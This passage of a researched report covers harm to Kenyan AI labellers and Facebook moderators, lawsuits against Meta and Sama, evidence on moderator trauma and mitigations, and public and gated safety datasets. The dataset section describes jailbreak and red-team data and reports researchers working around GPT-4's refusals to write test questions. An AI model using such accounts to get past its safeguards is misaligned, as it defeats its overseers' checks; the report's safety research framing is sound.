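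Even by the companies' own accounts, nobody who knew the law on abuse images checked the order before workers started to fill it. Those workers were the first at risk, both of seeing the images and of committing a crime by collecting them. In their statements to TIME, neither company mentioned deleting the files or reporting them to NCMEC.

Four employees said managers had given the labellers a different explanation for the cancellation, blaming an article about Sama's Facebook moderators that TIME published on 14 February 2022. Three days after the article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Bad publicity and the illegal images may both have contributed.

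The cancellation protected the labellers from further exposure but cost them money. Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled staff telling managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

### Who was responsible for the workers

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling, six to nine times what a worker took home. Sama said this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse tasks without penalty.

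Under this arrangement, OpenAI controlled the material, but Sama was responsible for the people reading it. OpenAI chose the passages and decided what the labels meant. In March 2022 a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers how to classify a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document Perrigo saw records no answer. Sama managed the labellers' output, pay and access to counselling. The workers had to live with any lasting illness, and some no longer had a job.

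OpenAI could have written limits on exposure into the contract and checked that Sama kept to them. It could also have afforded higher pay. OpenAI valued the contracts at about $150,000 over the whole partnership, enough for 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Doubling take-home pay for those hours would have cost roughly $16,000 to $24,000 before tax.

### Which workers trained AI and which moderated Facebook

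The main court cases come from other Sama workers, who did different jobs for Meta, Facebook's owner:

| Workers | What they did | Court action |
|---|---|---|
| About three dozen labellers, 2021–22 | Labelled text to train OpenAI's filter | None of the cases below concerns this work |
| Daniel Motaung and about 185 other moderators, until 2023 | Reviewed Facebook posts and removed those that broke its rules | Cases filed in 2022 and 2023 |
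| 30 former workers, until 2026 | Labelled images, audio and video to train Meta's AI | Claim for 3.6 billion shillings, 2026 |

Moderators, who decide whether posts stay on a platform, may have to look at the same kind of material as labellers, whose decisions become training examples for a model. The moderators' court cases matter to labellers because they could settle whether a technology company is liable for conditions at its contractor.

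### Whether a foreign company can be sued in Kenya

Motaung, a South African, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's labour court in May 2022. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists his allegations as human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. The larger group sued in March 2023, when Sama was closing its moderation business. They called the redundancies a sham and said Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

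The moderators also compared their pay of about $2.20 an hour with the $18 to $20 they said colleagues earned elsewhere (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Meta, Sama and Majorel denied the claims and said professionals had looked after the moderators' mental health.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland, did no business in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court refused to remove Meta from either case. In June 2023 a judge ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care. The court described Meta as the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's software. Mediation failed that October, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

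Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024. Its reasoning, set out in Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), was narrower than the headlines suggested. The judges held that several disputed points were questions of fact, which a court should decide at a full trial after hearing evidence:

- whether Meta does business in Kenya through its online platforms
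- whether Meta employed the moderators
- whether the alleged violations happened in Kenya

Meta's lawyer pointed out that Sama had accepted full responsibility as Motaung's employer. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, argued from an earlier Kenyan case that whoever assigns and supervises outsourced work cannot avoid liability when it harms a worker. The judges did not choose between these arguments. If a trial court accepts Mutemi's argument, a developer that writes labelling rules and answers labellers' questions might be liable too.

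In a separate decision, the appeal court set aside the June 2023 orders on working conditions because the judge had made final orders at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The moderators can therefore take Meta to trial, but they can't rely on an earlier finding that it employed them.

The cases against Meta have moved slowly. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that the labour court postponed another ruling in Motaung's case in February 2026, almost four years after he sued. A third case, over hate speech during the war in Ethiopia, was due back in Kenya's High Court on 12 November 2026. It concerns people harmed by Facebook posts rather than the workers who reviewed them.

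### The psychiatric evidence

The moderators' petition lists insomnia, panic attacks, flashbacks, hallucinations and nightmares about the posts they had reviewed, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. A doctor named in the press as Dr Kanyanya later examined moderators for the case. More than 140 of the roughly 190 people suing, or nearly three-quarters, were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, according to the Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused ‘severe PTSD’*.

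Kanyanya examined them about a year after they stopped moderating. In a statement quoted in News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*, he said many were "still in a precarious emotional state". After that long, he was unlikely to be recording only a short-lived reaction to the work.

The diagnoses are weaker evidence of what caused the illness. The people examined were seeking compensation and had lost their jobs and, in many cases, their work permits. Some had fled war or persecution. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) includes an interview with an Ethiopian moderator who had been tortured and imprisoned in his own country before he came to Kenya. At Sama, he opened a video of a massacre and recognised friends among the victims. A trial court would have to separate the effects of the job from those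 of earlier trauma, and it has no examinations from before the moderators were hired to use as a comparison.

That difficulty does not excuse the employer. Sama had hired speakers of African languages to review posts from their own region, so it could have foreseen that some would see violence from a war they had fled. Examining workers when they were hired would have helped both sides in court and might have kept the most vulnerable people out of the job.

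News reports differ on how much money the group wants. AP put the claim at $1.6 billion. News Central lists 80 million shillings per person for forced labour, mental distress and discrimination, which comes to about $115 million for 185 people, but it may not list every claim.

### The claim by 30 former workers

The newest case concerns people who trained AI. Muthoni calls the 30 claimants moderators, but their statements mainly describe labelling. One, whom the court papers call MAE, said he classified, transcribed and annotated images, audio and video for Meta. He says everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, and nobody had told him to expect this. He alleges that the material included sexual and violent content involving children aged 13 to 18, and that Sama gave the workers no support.

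Later work involved footage from Meta's smart glasses, which MAE said showed bombings, gunfights and strangling in real time. He said Sama threatened staff over confidentiality after information about this project leaked, and then made them redundant. He lost his job on 30 April 2026.

The claimants want 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, for violations of their labour and human rights. Muthoni also puts the claim at 100 million shillings each, which would total only 3 billion for 30 people. The allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

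In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave content moderation and text labelling to concentrate on computer vision, which teaches software to interpret images. If MAE's account is right, Sama's workers were still exposed to harmful material after it gave up sensitive work. A company that labels ordinary video for a consumer product can still receive scenes of sex or violence, and its staff may get less preparation than a team hired to read abusive text, because the contract does not describe the work as sensitive.

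### What a confidentiality agreement prevents

The 30 claimants also want the court to cancel their confidentiality agreement. MAE said Sama made him sign it after he complained about the content. The agreement prohibited workers from disclosing any information, even after it ended. An exit form barred them from discussing the company or their work for another five years. In March 2026 a manager told staff not to answer journalists and to forward any request to the press office.

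Such agreements can legitimately protect the people shown in the images, the privacy of anyone filmed by smart glasses, and details that might help someone evade a filter. But a ban on disclosing "any information" could also cover a conversation with a doctor. A worker with nightmares about a particular video may need to describe it to get useful treatment. If she fears being sued, she may tell an outside doctor only that work is stressful, or speak only to the counsellor her employer provides.

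A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a patient or a witness, but workers may not know that, and they may not even have a copy of the agreement. Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator, asked Sama for the data it held about her and received only part of the agreement she had signed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Secrecy also makes a case harder to prove. A worker who claims that a job caused PTSD has to show what the job involved, but the employer or its client holds the images and the work records. The 30 claimants filed links to some of the content, along with what appears to be a training manual, under code names. In Motaung's case, lawyers for Meta and Sama asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, arguing that publicity could prejudice the proceedings. About 80 non-profits supported him.

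A narrower agreement could protect the people in the images without silencing the workers. It could forbid labellers to copy files or identify anyone shown, while expressly allowing them to describe their work to doctors, lawyers, labour inspectors and unions. Workers should also be able to keep a copy of the agreement.

### What the workers have organised

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT announced plans for an African Content Moderators Union. One of its founders, Richard Mathenge, spent two years at Sama as a data annotator and team leader. In *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary with three former colleagues, Mathenge calls for living wages, transparent pay, fair recruitment, training that leads to better jobs and common labour standards for the industry. He also wants employers to give unions a part in decisions.

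The Data Labelers Association represents people who prepare data for AI and has 1,100 members. It worked with WageIndicator, an organisation that compares pay, on a survey described in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). Of the 57 data workers who replied, six in ten found the work mentally exhausting and nine in ten worried about their future. The survey was small and voluntary, and it took place during mass layoffs, which probably increased the worry.

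The association wants technology companies to find out how much their contractors pay workers and how they treat them. It favours a minimum rate that covers the costs freelancers bear themselves, such as insurance, electricity and internet access. In the survey, none of the women and only two in ten of the men earned that much. The association credits publicity with one modest improvement at CloudFactory, another outsourcing company, which now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects.

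*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan digital rights group, wants compensation for affected workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Regulation would help workers who cannot wait years for a trial.

### The companies' best case

Sama presents itself as an ethical employer that offers living wages, medical cover and mental health support. The strongest independent evidence on this comes from Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that scores employers, which confirmed that Sama paid its workers on time and above the legal minimum. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238). That was well above workers' average monthly earnings from their main job in the WageIndicator survey, about 21,850 shillings for women and 26,100 for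 men, though the survey did not adjust those averages for hours.

But $238 is about what OpenAI's junior labellers had earned four years earlier, including their bonus for explicit content. Fairwork also found that Sama left out food for dependants when it calculated a living wage, and that its lowest salary fell below independent estimates that included dependants. Workers in Kenya and Uganda described living "hand to mouth".

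A schedule that the 30 claimants filed in court shows that Sama set aside 28 minutes a day for wellbeing. But workers told Fairwork that wellness sessions and other compulsory activities could fall outside paid hours. Sama then changed its policy to count them as working time and extended its illness and injury policy to cover mental health conditions caused by work.

Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten in 2025, down from five in 2023. It could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of 24 earlier promises. Fairwork's 32 interviews were not a representative sample, but Sama had refused to let Fairwork enter its offices or survey the whole workforce. A missing point means Fairwork lacked evidence of good practice, which does not prove bad practice.

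The companies also argue that stricter rules or more lawsuits could send the work to another country. Kenya's government is trying to create jobs in outsourcing, and the World Bank estimates youth unemployment at 11.9%. When Meta ended its AI contract with Sama in April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies, mostly among people who trained AI, according to Hapa Kenya (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work, as reported in Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

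The redundancies show how much Sama's workers depended on one client, but they don't show that labour rights drove that client away. The claimants link the job losses to the leak about smart glasses. Higher wages alone also seem unlikely to make a developer leave, since wages were a small part of what OpenAI paid. Liability for hundreds of cases of PTSD would be a much stronger reason to move. Governments could reduce that incentive by holding companies responsible for their contractors in any country, so that moving the work would not remove the liability.

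Kenya's parliament, by contrast, has considered the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which Fairwork says could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour and human rights violations. Tech workers have challenged the bill in the High Court, arguing that the Senate passed it unconstitutionally and that it resulted from industry lobbying after the cases against Meta and Sama (Nderi, 2025, *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*). Limiting liability might keep some jobs in Kenya, but workers who became ill would have fewer ways to get compensation, and contractors would have less reason to prevent illness.

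## What viewing abusive material does to reviewers, and what reduces the harm

Nearly three-quarters of the moderators suing Meta in Kenya had a diagnosis of severe PTSD, but people who go to court over an illness are not a representative sample of everyone who does the work. Studies of people still in the job find much lower rates of PTSD, from about one in 20 to one in four, depending largely on how the researchers measured it.

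### How common the illness is

People with PTSD have flashbacks or other unwanted memories, avoid reminders and feel constantly on edge. Under the American diagnostic manual, seeing images of a trauma counts as a possible cause of PTSD only if the viewing is part of the person's job.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the level that suggests PTSD, and 48% scored above the level for depression. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

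The team then recruited 19 moderators around Seattle and compared them with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support and did not expect to see distressing material. Trainee clinical psychologists also interviewed everyone.

| | 19 moderators | 26 labellers and support staff |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by interview | 5% (one person) | 0% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% | 0% |
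| Major depression in the past, by interview | 58% | 27% |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

The questionnaire suggested PTSD in five moderators, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Poor sleep or irritability can raise a questionnaire score whatever the cause, whereas an interviewer can ask about the cause. If the questionnaire overstated PTSD by as much among the international moderators, their true rate would be about 5%. But one case among 19 people is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 26%.

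Even so, the interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly worse than the other group's, though mostly far too mild for a diagnosis. The depression is harder to attribute to the job, because some of the past episodes may have started before the job did.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one entertainment-industry contractor. On a ten-question screening test, 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress. An earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, had put the figure at 35%, but that survey was open to anyone who found it online. The newer survey's high response rate makes it more trustworthy, although its moderators were younger and had spent less time in the job than those in the earlier one.

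### Why the true rates could be higher or lower

People in distress have more reason to answer a survey about distress, which pushes estimates up, but surveys of current staff miss anyone who became too ill to continue, which pushes them down. Research on the police has similar limits. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, used an anonymous online survey to reach 500 American investigators, forensic examiners and others. Strickland, Kloess and Larkin (2023), in *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, studied police analysts who view CSAM daily, and their title quotes the phrase "you cannot unsee the darker side of life". Such accounts help readers understand what the work is like, but they can't be used to estimate how many people it harms.

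Neither Gauthier's team nor Spence and DeMarco examined moderators before they started the job, so their studies, like the Kenyan diagnoses, can't separate the job's effects from earlier illness. Nearly a third of the Seattle labellers and support staff scored above the cut-off for depression. If their own work contributed to this, comparing moderators with them would understate the harm.

Confidentiality agreements probably keep some of the worst workplaces out of research, because staff who fear being sued are less likely to take part. Companies also keep their own studies private, and Spence and DeMarco note that publishing them could expose an employer to legal claims. Secrecy may also harm moderators directly. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. Telling people may have helped,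 or moderators who felt worse may have told fewer people.

The uncertainty about PTSD rates matters because so many people do this work. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, put the number of reviewers in the hundreds of thousands. For every 100,000 reviewers, a PTSD rate of 26% rather than 5% would mean 21,000 more people with the disorder.

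### Blurring and greyscale

Facebook lets its moderators blur pictures or show them in greyscale. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested both filters on American online workers, few of whom had ever moderated content. Participants judged 32 pictures, most of them disturbing, against Facebook's rules. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind involuntarily.

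In one experiment researchers assigned each person a format at random, and in another people chose their own. The table also includes two older trials that Lewitzka's team summarises, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019) and Das and colleagues (2020).

| Trial | Participants | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Lewitzka and colleagues, format assigned | 309 online workers | No difference in mood, anxiety or unwanted memories |
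| Lewitzka and colleagues, format chosen | 365 online workers | No benefit; those who chose a filter found their unwanted memories slightly more distressing |
| Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan | 113 working moderators, two weeks without a filter and then two with one | Greyscale raised positive mood and blurring lowered it; neither changed negative mood |
| Das and colleagues | Mock moderators in six groups | People who could adjust the blur with a slider had better mood than those with no blur; a fixed blur made no clear difference |

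Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan's result is more realistic because their moderators were doing their actual jobs. But every moderator saw the unfiltered pictures first and knew what had changed, so some may have felt better because they expected to. Expectations can mislead people about these filters. In Lewitzka's experiment, two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it had softened the pictures, yet their mood and anxiety worsened about as much as everyone else's. People who saw blurred pictures also reported working hard to imagine the missing details, which may have cancelled any benefit.

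These experiments suggest that a fixed filter is unlikely to have a large benefit, at least in a short session with still pictures. They don't rule out a small benefit that builds up over months, and they did not include video or CSAM.

Accuracy barely changed. Participants were randomly assigned a format, and of 14 pictures that clearly broke the rules, they caught an average of 13.56 unfiltered, 13.45 blurred and 13.43 in greyscale. However, the researchers had already excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14, and had adjusted the blur until people could tell what each picture showed. Both steps would hide a serious loss of accuracy. *HateBuffer* (2025) also reports that earlier trials of the filters found no loss, whereas *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) warns that blurring often removes information moderators need. For CSAM, the warning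 seems more relevant, because a reviewer deciding whether someone is 17 or 19 depends on the details that blurring removes.

### Sound, time limits and choice of material

Guides for journalists recommend imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, randomly gave that instruction to about half of 202 people doing a similar moderation task. In both groups, anxiety rose from about 9 to 14 on a scale from 6 to 24. People who had imagined the glass had unwanted memories just as often as the others, though the memories were somewhat less vivid and intrusive. McDonough's team also describes a trial in which pictures of baby animals during breaks left experienced moderators more stressed.

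The evidence for muting the sound is weaker than its popularity suggests. *AURA* (2024) lists it among techniques researchers have explored, along with slowing videos down, hiding faces and playing Tetris right after viewing. In late 2025, Gauthier and colleagues were still calling for trials that test altering sound and pictures, and for studies of what happens when employers limit exposure.

Until employers run such studies, the case for time limits depends on surveys, which disagree. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. That second group scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. If daily exposure causes the difference, rotating the work so nobody does it every day could prevent much of the harm. But the survey counted content that moderators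 found distressing, and people who are already unwell may find more content distressing.

Gauthier's team found no clear link between moderators' symptoms and the hours they spent on distressing material each day. Most spent about four hours or less, perhaps because employers already set limits, so the study provides little evidence about longer daily exposure. It also can't establish that four hours is safe.

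Letting people choose which categories they review is a common recommendation, but the trials described here tested only a choice of picture format. Choosing categories could improve accuracy, because willing reviewers may concentrate better, or reduce it, because a small pool of volunteers may tire. A stronger reason to offer the choice is that someone who was abused as a child should not have to look at child abuse to keep a job.

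### Counselling and resilience programmes

Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025), a press release about Spence and DeMarco's survey, claims that a wellbeing service for moderators "made a real difference in improving their mental health". The survey supports a weaker claim. Moderators who used the service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to others' suffering) than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. About 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Because the survey took place only once, it could have missed a real benefit of the service if the most distressed moderators were the most likely to use it.

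Distress was much more clearly associated with worry about confidentiality than with use of the service. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes other reasons moderators avoid counsellors, including fear of traumatising the counsellors. One contract worker without adequate insurance had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. *Protecting the Protectors* found that, among British police officers and staff who investigate CSAM, those who saw more barriers to support were also more likely to cope by withdrawing or ignoring the problem.

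The outsourcing company TaskUs runs a resilience programme during paid hours, with sessions on topics such as calming the nervous system. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), a study by the company's own researchers, followed 311 moderators who were offered the programme. Their secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

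Savio and colleagues interpret the steady stress scores as a sign that the programme protects people, but acknowledge that they can't prove it without a control group. Stress might have stayed level anyway, since TaskUs screens applicants for their ability to cope and the study included only people who had lasted at least five months. Only 131 people completed a third survey, at an average of about 14 months in the job. Their average stress score started at 20.2, whereas the published averages imply that the other 180 started at about 21.8. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because of the work.

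The TaskUs researchers argue that denying moderators the programme for the sake of a comparison would be unethical. Their argument depends on the programme working, which a trial would test. A company could introduce a new version at its offices in random order and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. Nobody would lose existing support, and accuracy scores, which employers already collect, would show any effect on the work.

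### Whether AI removes the problem

Hash matching and classifiers spare people a lot of viewing, but reviewers still have to decide disputed cases and audit the classifiers' labels, including a sample of the material labeled harmless. Without those checks, a model trained on a classifier's labels could inherit weaknesses such as a low detection rate for Black children.

A more precise classifier can also make each hour of the remaining work worse. OpenAI estimates that its new CSAM classifier would flag about half as many images as its old tool while finding roughly as much abuse. Reviewers would then spend about half as many hours in total but see roughly the same number of abuse images. If the company halved the staff, each remaining reviewer would see nearly twice as many abuse images a day. If it instead kept everyone and halved their time on this work, each would see about as many as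 before, with fewer innocent pictures in between.

It is uncertain whether that concentration makes reviewers more ill. Spence and DeMarco's finding on daily exposure suggests it might, but they did not study the effect of better classifiers. At TaskUs, teams assigned to the most extreme content still received harmless and ambiguous items, so automation had not left them with only the worst material. Amazon's reviewers saw the opposite of concentration, because nearly all of the million matches they checked were false. Researchers would have to follow the same reviewers before and after their employer improves its classifier to settle the question.

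### Red teamers

Red teamers face a further strain because they have to think like an abuser, write the request and record what the model produces, whereas moderators judge what somebody else has made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that this repeated role-playing gives red teamers distinct mental health needs. British testers authorised to try to generate CSAM would have to play the abuser and look at the resulting images.

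*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on how red teaming affects the people who do it, although one study of AI content workers suggests that red teamers, moderators and labellers have similar difficulties. It proposes warnings, breaks, mood monitoring and a right to refuse topics. Developers can also have one model attack another, but *AURA* notes doubts about whether automated tools find enough harms and how far they reduce human exposure.

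### What an exposure policy should contain

The evidence gives employers better grounds for reducing how much people view than for relying on filters or counselling to make viewing safe. A defensible policy would cover labellers, moderators and red teamers, including those who work for contractors, and would require the employer to:

- run hash matching first, and justify each extra person who has to view an item
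- limit both hours and the number of abusive items, so that a better classifier does not silently double the dose
- treat four hours a day as a ceiling, because so little is known about longer exposure, and rotate people so that they have days without any
- let people refuse a category or move to other work without losing pay, unlike Sama's labellers, most of whom lost a bonus when they left explicit material
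- offer adjustable blurring, greyscale and muted sound as options, but never as a reason to raise quotas
- pay for independent counselling, keep managers from learning who uses it, and let workers describe what they have seen to a doctor or therapist

Spence's *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* also recommends teaching moderators about trauma and its symptoms, because such training has helped in comparable professions. The training is inexpensive enough to offer while trials continue.

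The employer should also pay outside clinicians to interview reviewers when they are hired, at regular intervals and after they leave. Managers should see only group results, or reviewers will have good reason to hide their symptoms. Publishing those results alongside error rates would let other companies learn which protections work and whether any make labels less accurate.

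## Public and gated datasets of harmful text

Developers can reduce how many people have to read abusive text by reusing text that somebody has already labelled. They can usually publish such text lawfully. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, most of them from universities. Anyone who downloads such a dataset gets the same examples, whether they want to build a filter or a harmful chatbot.

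### What the datasets contain and how developers use them

The simplest datasets list requests that a chatbot should refuse. Others add answers from one or more models and label whether each answer is safe. Red-team records contain whole conversations in which a person tried to make a model misbehave.

A text classifier can learn from requests alone or from requests paired with their answers. The answer matters because a model can respond safely to a harmful request. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds that a filter should recognise refusals. If a user asks "How to kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a computer program, a correct answer and a refusal are both harmless, but the refusal is a mistake. The paper's classifier, also called WildGuard, therefore judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the model refused.

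Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests often relies on comparisons between answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this. Workers tried to make a chatbot say harmful things, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, which gives less harmful replies higher scores.

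Anthropic used the scores to make two safer chatbots. One wrote 16 replies to each message and showed only the two with the highest scores. It was the hardest to attack, though it tended to avoid harm by giving evasive replies. Anthropic trained the other with reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that its replies score higher. This was the only kind in the study that became harder to attack as it got larger.

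### Four releases from 2022 to 2024

Wang, Li and colleagues made Do-Not-Answer, and Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University made BeaverTails. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, released WildGuard, the WildGuardMix data used to build it, and a related dataset called WildJailbreak.

| Dataset | Size | Where the text came from | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team data, 2022 | 38,961 conversations | 324 American crowdworkers and Anthropic's own models | GitHub, under the MIT licence |
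| BeaverTails, 2023 | 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs | Questions mainly from Anthropic's data; answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B | Open download, under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence |
| Do-Not-Answer, 2023 | 939 questions and 5,634 answers | Questions from GPT-4; answers from six models | GitHub |
| WildGuardMix, 2024 | About 92,000 labelled examples | Mostly models, plus real users and older datasets | Hugging Face, after accepting terms |
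| WildJailbreak, 2024 | About 262,000 prompt-and-response pairs | Models | Hugging Face, after accepting terms |

Anthropic's dataset is the most expensive of these to reproduce by hand. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. The data is less varied than its size suggests, because about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks and some of them reused templates.

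*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, but that figure counts each pair once for every person who labelled it, about 3.3 times on average. Labellers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm or terrorism. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe". When the team used a smaller version of the dataset to train Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 judged the new model's replies less harmful than the original's in 83% of comparisons.

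Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *Do-Not-Answer*, a dataset of questions, to test chatbots' safeguards cheaply. GPT-4 tended to refuse to write the questions, even when told they were for research, so the team had to work around this. They then found that a small, cheap classifier could grade chatbots' answers about as well as GPT-4. But a responsible chatbot should decline or push back on every question, so a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

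WildGuardMix corrects for this by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It also has many jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Rao and colleagues found that existing open classifiers performed fairly well on direct requests but poorly on jailbreaks. When they placed WildGuard between users and a chatbot, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%.

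These datasets share some of their text. BeaverTails reuses the opening questions from Anthropic's conversations, and WildGuardMix includes a sample of Anthropic's prompts. A labelling mistake or a stray personal detail can therefore spread from one dataset to the next. If Anthropic withdrew its data, some of the text would survive in the newer datasets, as happened with withdrawn collections of face photographs.

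The four releases are now mainly of historical interest as tests, because developers have long since replaced the chatbots that Anthropic's workers attacked and those that Wang's team graded. Researchers have kept publishing new datasets. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) introduces Answerable-or-Not, a set of 2,440 prompts for training filters that run on a user's own device. A model should answer half of the prompts and reject the other half. The researchers got both halves by asking ChatGPT for prompts that it could or could not answer, so the initial labels reflected one model's judgment of what to refuse. They published the dataset under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, and acknowledged that doing so meant distributing risky prompts.

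### How gating works on Hugging Face

A gated dataset has a public page, but visitors cannot open or download its files until they have requested access. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains the procedure for models, and Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes the same approval settings for datasets:

1. The user logs in and agrees to share a username and email address with the publisher. The publisher can add questions about the user's employer, country or purpose, and a box to tick to accept conditions.
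2. Under automatic approval, which is the default, the user gets access immediately. Under manual approval, the publisher accepts or rejects each request.
3. The publisher can download a list of everyone who applied, with their names, email addresses, the time of each request and its outcome.
4. The publisher can withdraw anyone's access at any time without notice.

Automatic approval keeps almost nobody out, because anyone can open an account with a new email address and tick the box. But it does show each user the conditions and record who accepted them. Manual approval can be much stricter if the publisher checks who the applicants are. Publishers may do this outside Hugging Face, as Meta did when it took applications for its Llama 2 model on its own website. NVIDIA's *Authentication*, a help page for software users, lists the safety dataset Aegis v2 among those that require approval.

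Even manual approval does not control what happens after a download. *Hugging Face Gated Datasets*, an entry in an online tracker of data licences, notes that the gate controls access to the files on the site, not their later reuse. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so each member of a laboratory is supposed to apply. But no technical barrier stops an approved member from emailing the files to colleagues, and withdrawing that person's access does not delete any copies.

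A dataset's terms are the only restriction on passing it on, and some terms allow it. Creative Commons licences let people share copies, and the MIT licence also lets them sell copies. A publisher who gates a dataset but releases it under one of these licences gives approved users permission to republish it without the gate.

Open licences are also poor protection against misuse. Ji and colleagues write that they "emphatically condemn any malicious usage" of BeaverTails, but the licence they chose mainly restricts commercial use. A hobbyist who used the data to train an abusive chatbot and gave it away would not break that restriction. A publisher who wants to prohibit harmful uses and redistribution has to write separate terms. The publisher could also make small changes to each approved copy so that a leaked file could be traced to its source, though this would only help after the leak.

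The list of users is probably the most useful part of gating. Hugging Face's *Organizations* recommends access requests to organisations that need to track who uses a dataset for licensing or privacy reasons. If a publisher discovers illegal text or a serious labelling error, it can email everyone who had access and ask them to replace the file, whereas C3P had no such list for NudeNet.

### Ways to limit access

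Publishers can limit what they release as well as who receives it:

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What could still leak or be misused |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Read, test and train on everything | Everything |
| Prompts without answers | Test whether models refuse, and train filters for requests | The requests, but no instructions from the answers |
| Access for approved researchers | Read, test and train on everything | Every approved copy |
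| Outsiders' code runs on the holder's computers | Get scores for their own classifiers | The holder's copy, and any text that the code manages to send out |

Leaving the answers out of a dataset removes much of the danger, because a question about how to commit a crime rarely explains how to do it. The dataset also becomes much less useful, since a developer cannot train a filter to judge answers without examples of good and bad ones. Researchers can have models write new answers, but then somebody has to read and label them, and sharing datasets was supposed to reduce that exposure to harmful text.

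Restricting access to approved researchers keeps the answers available to some of the people who can use them, but the publisher has to decide who counts as a researcher. A university address is easy to check, but requiring one excludes independent developers such as Mark Russo. Each approved copy also weakens the protection.

If a dataset holder runs outsiders' code on its own computers, roughly as the Brazilian police do with abuse images, it has to check that the results it returns do not contain the harmful text. It may also have to limit the number of tests so that nobody can reconstruct examples from the scores.

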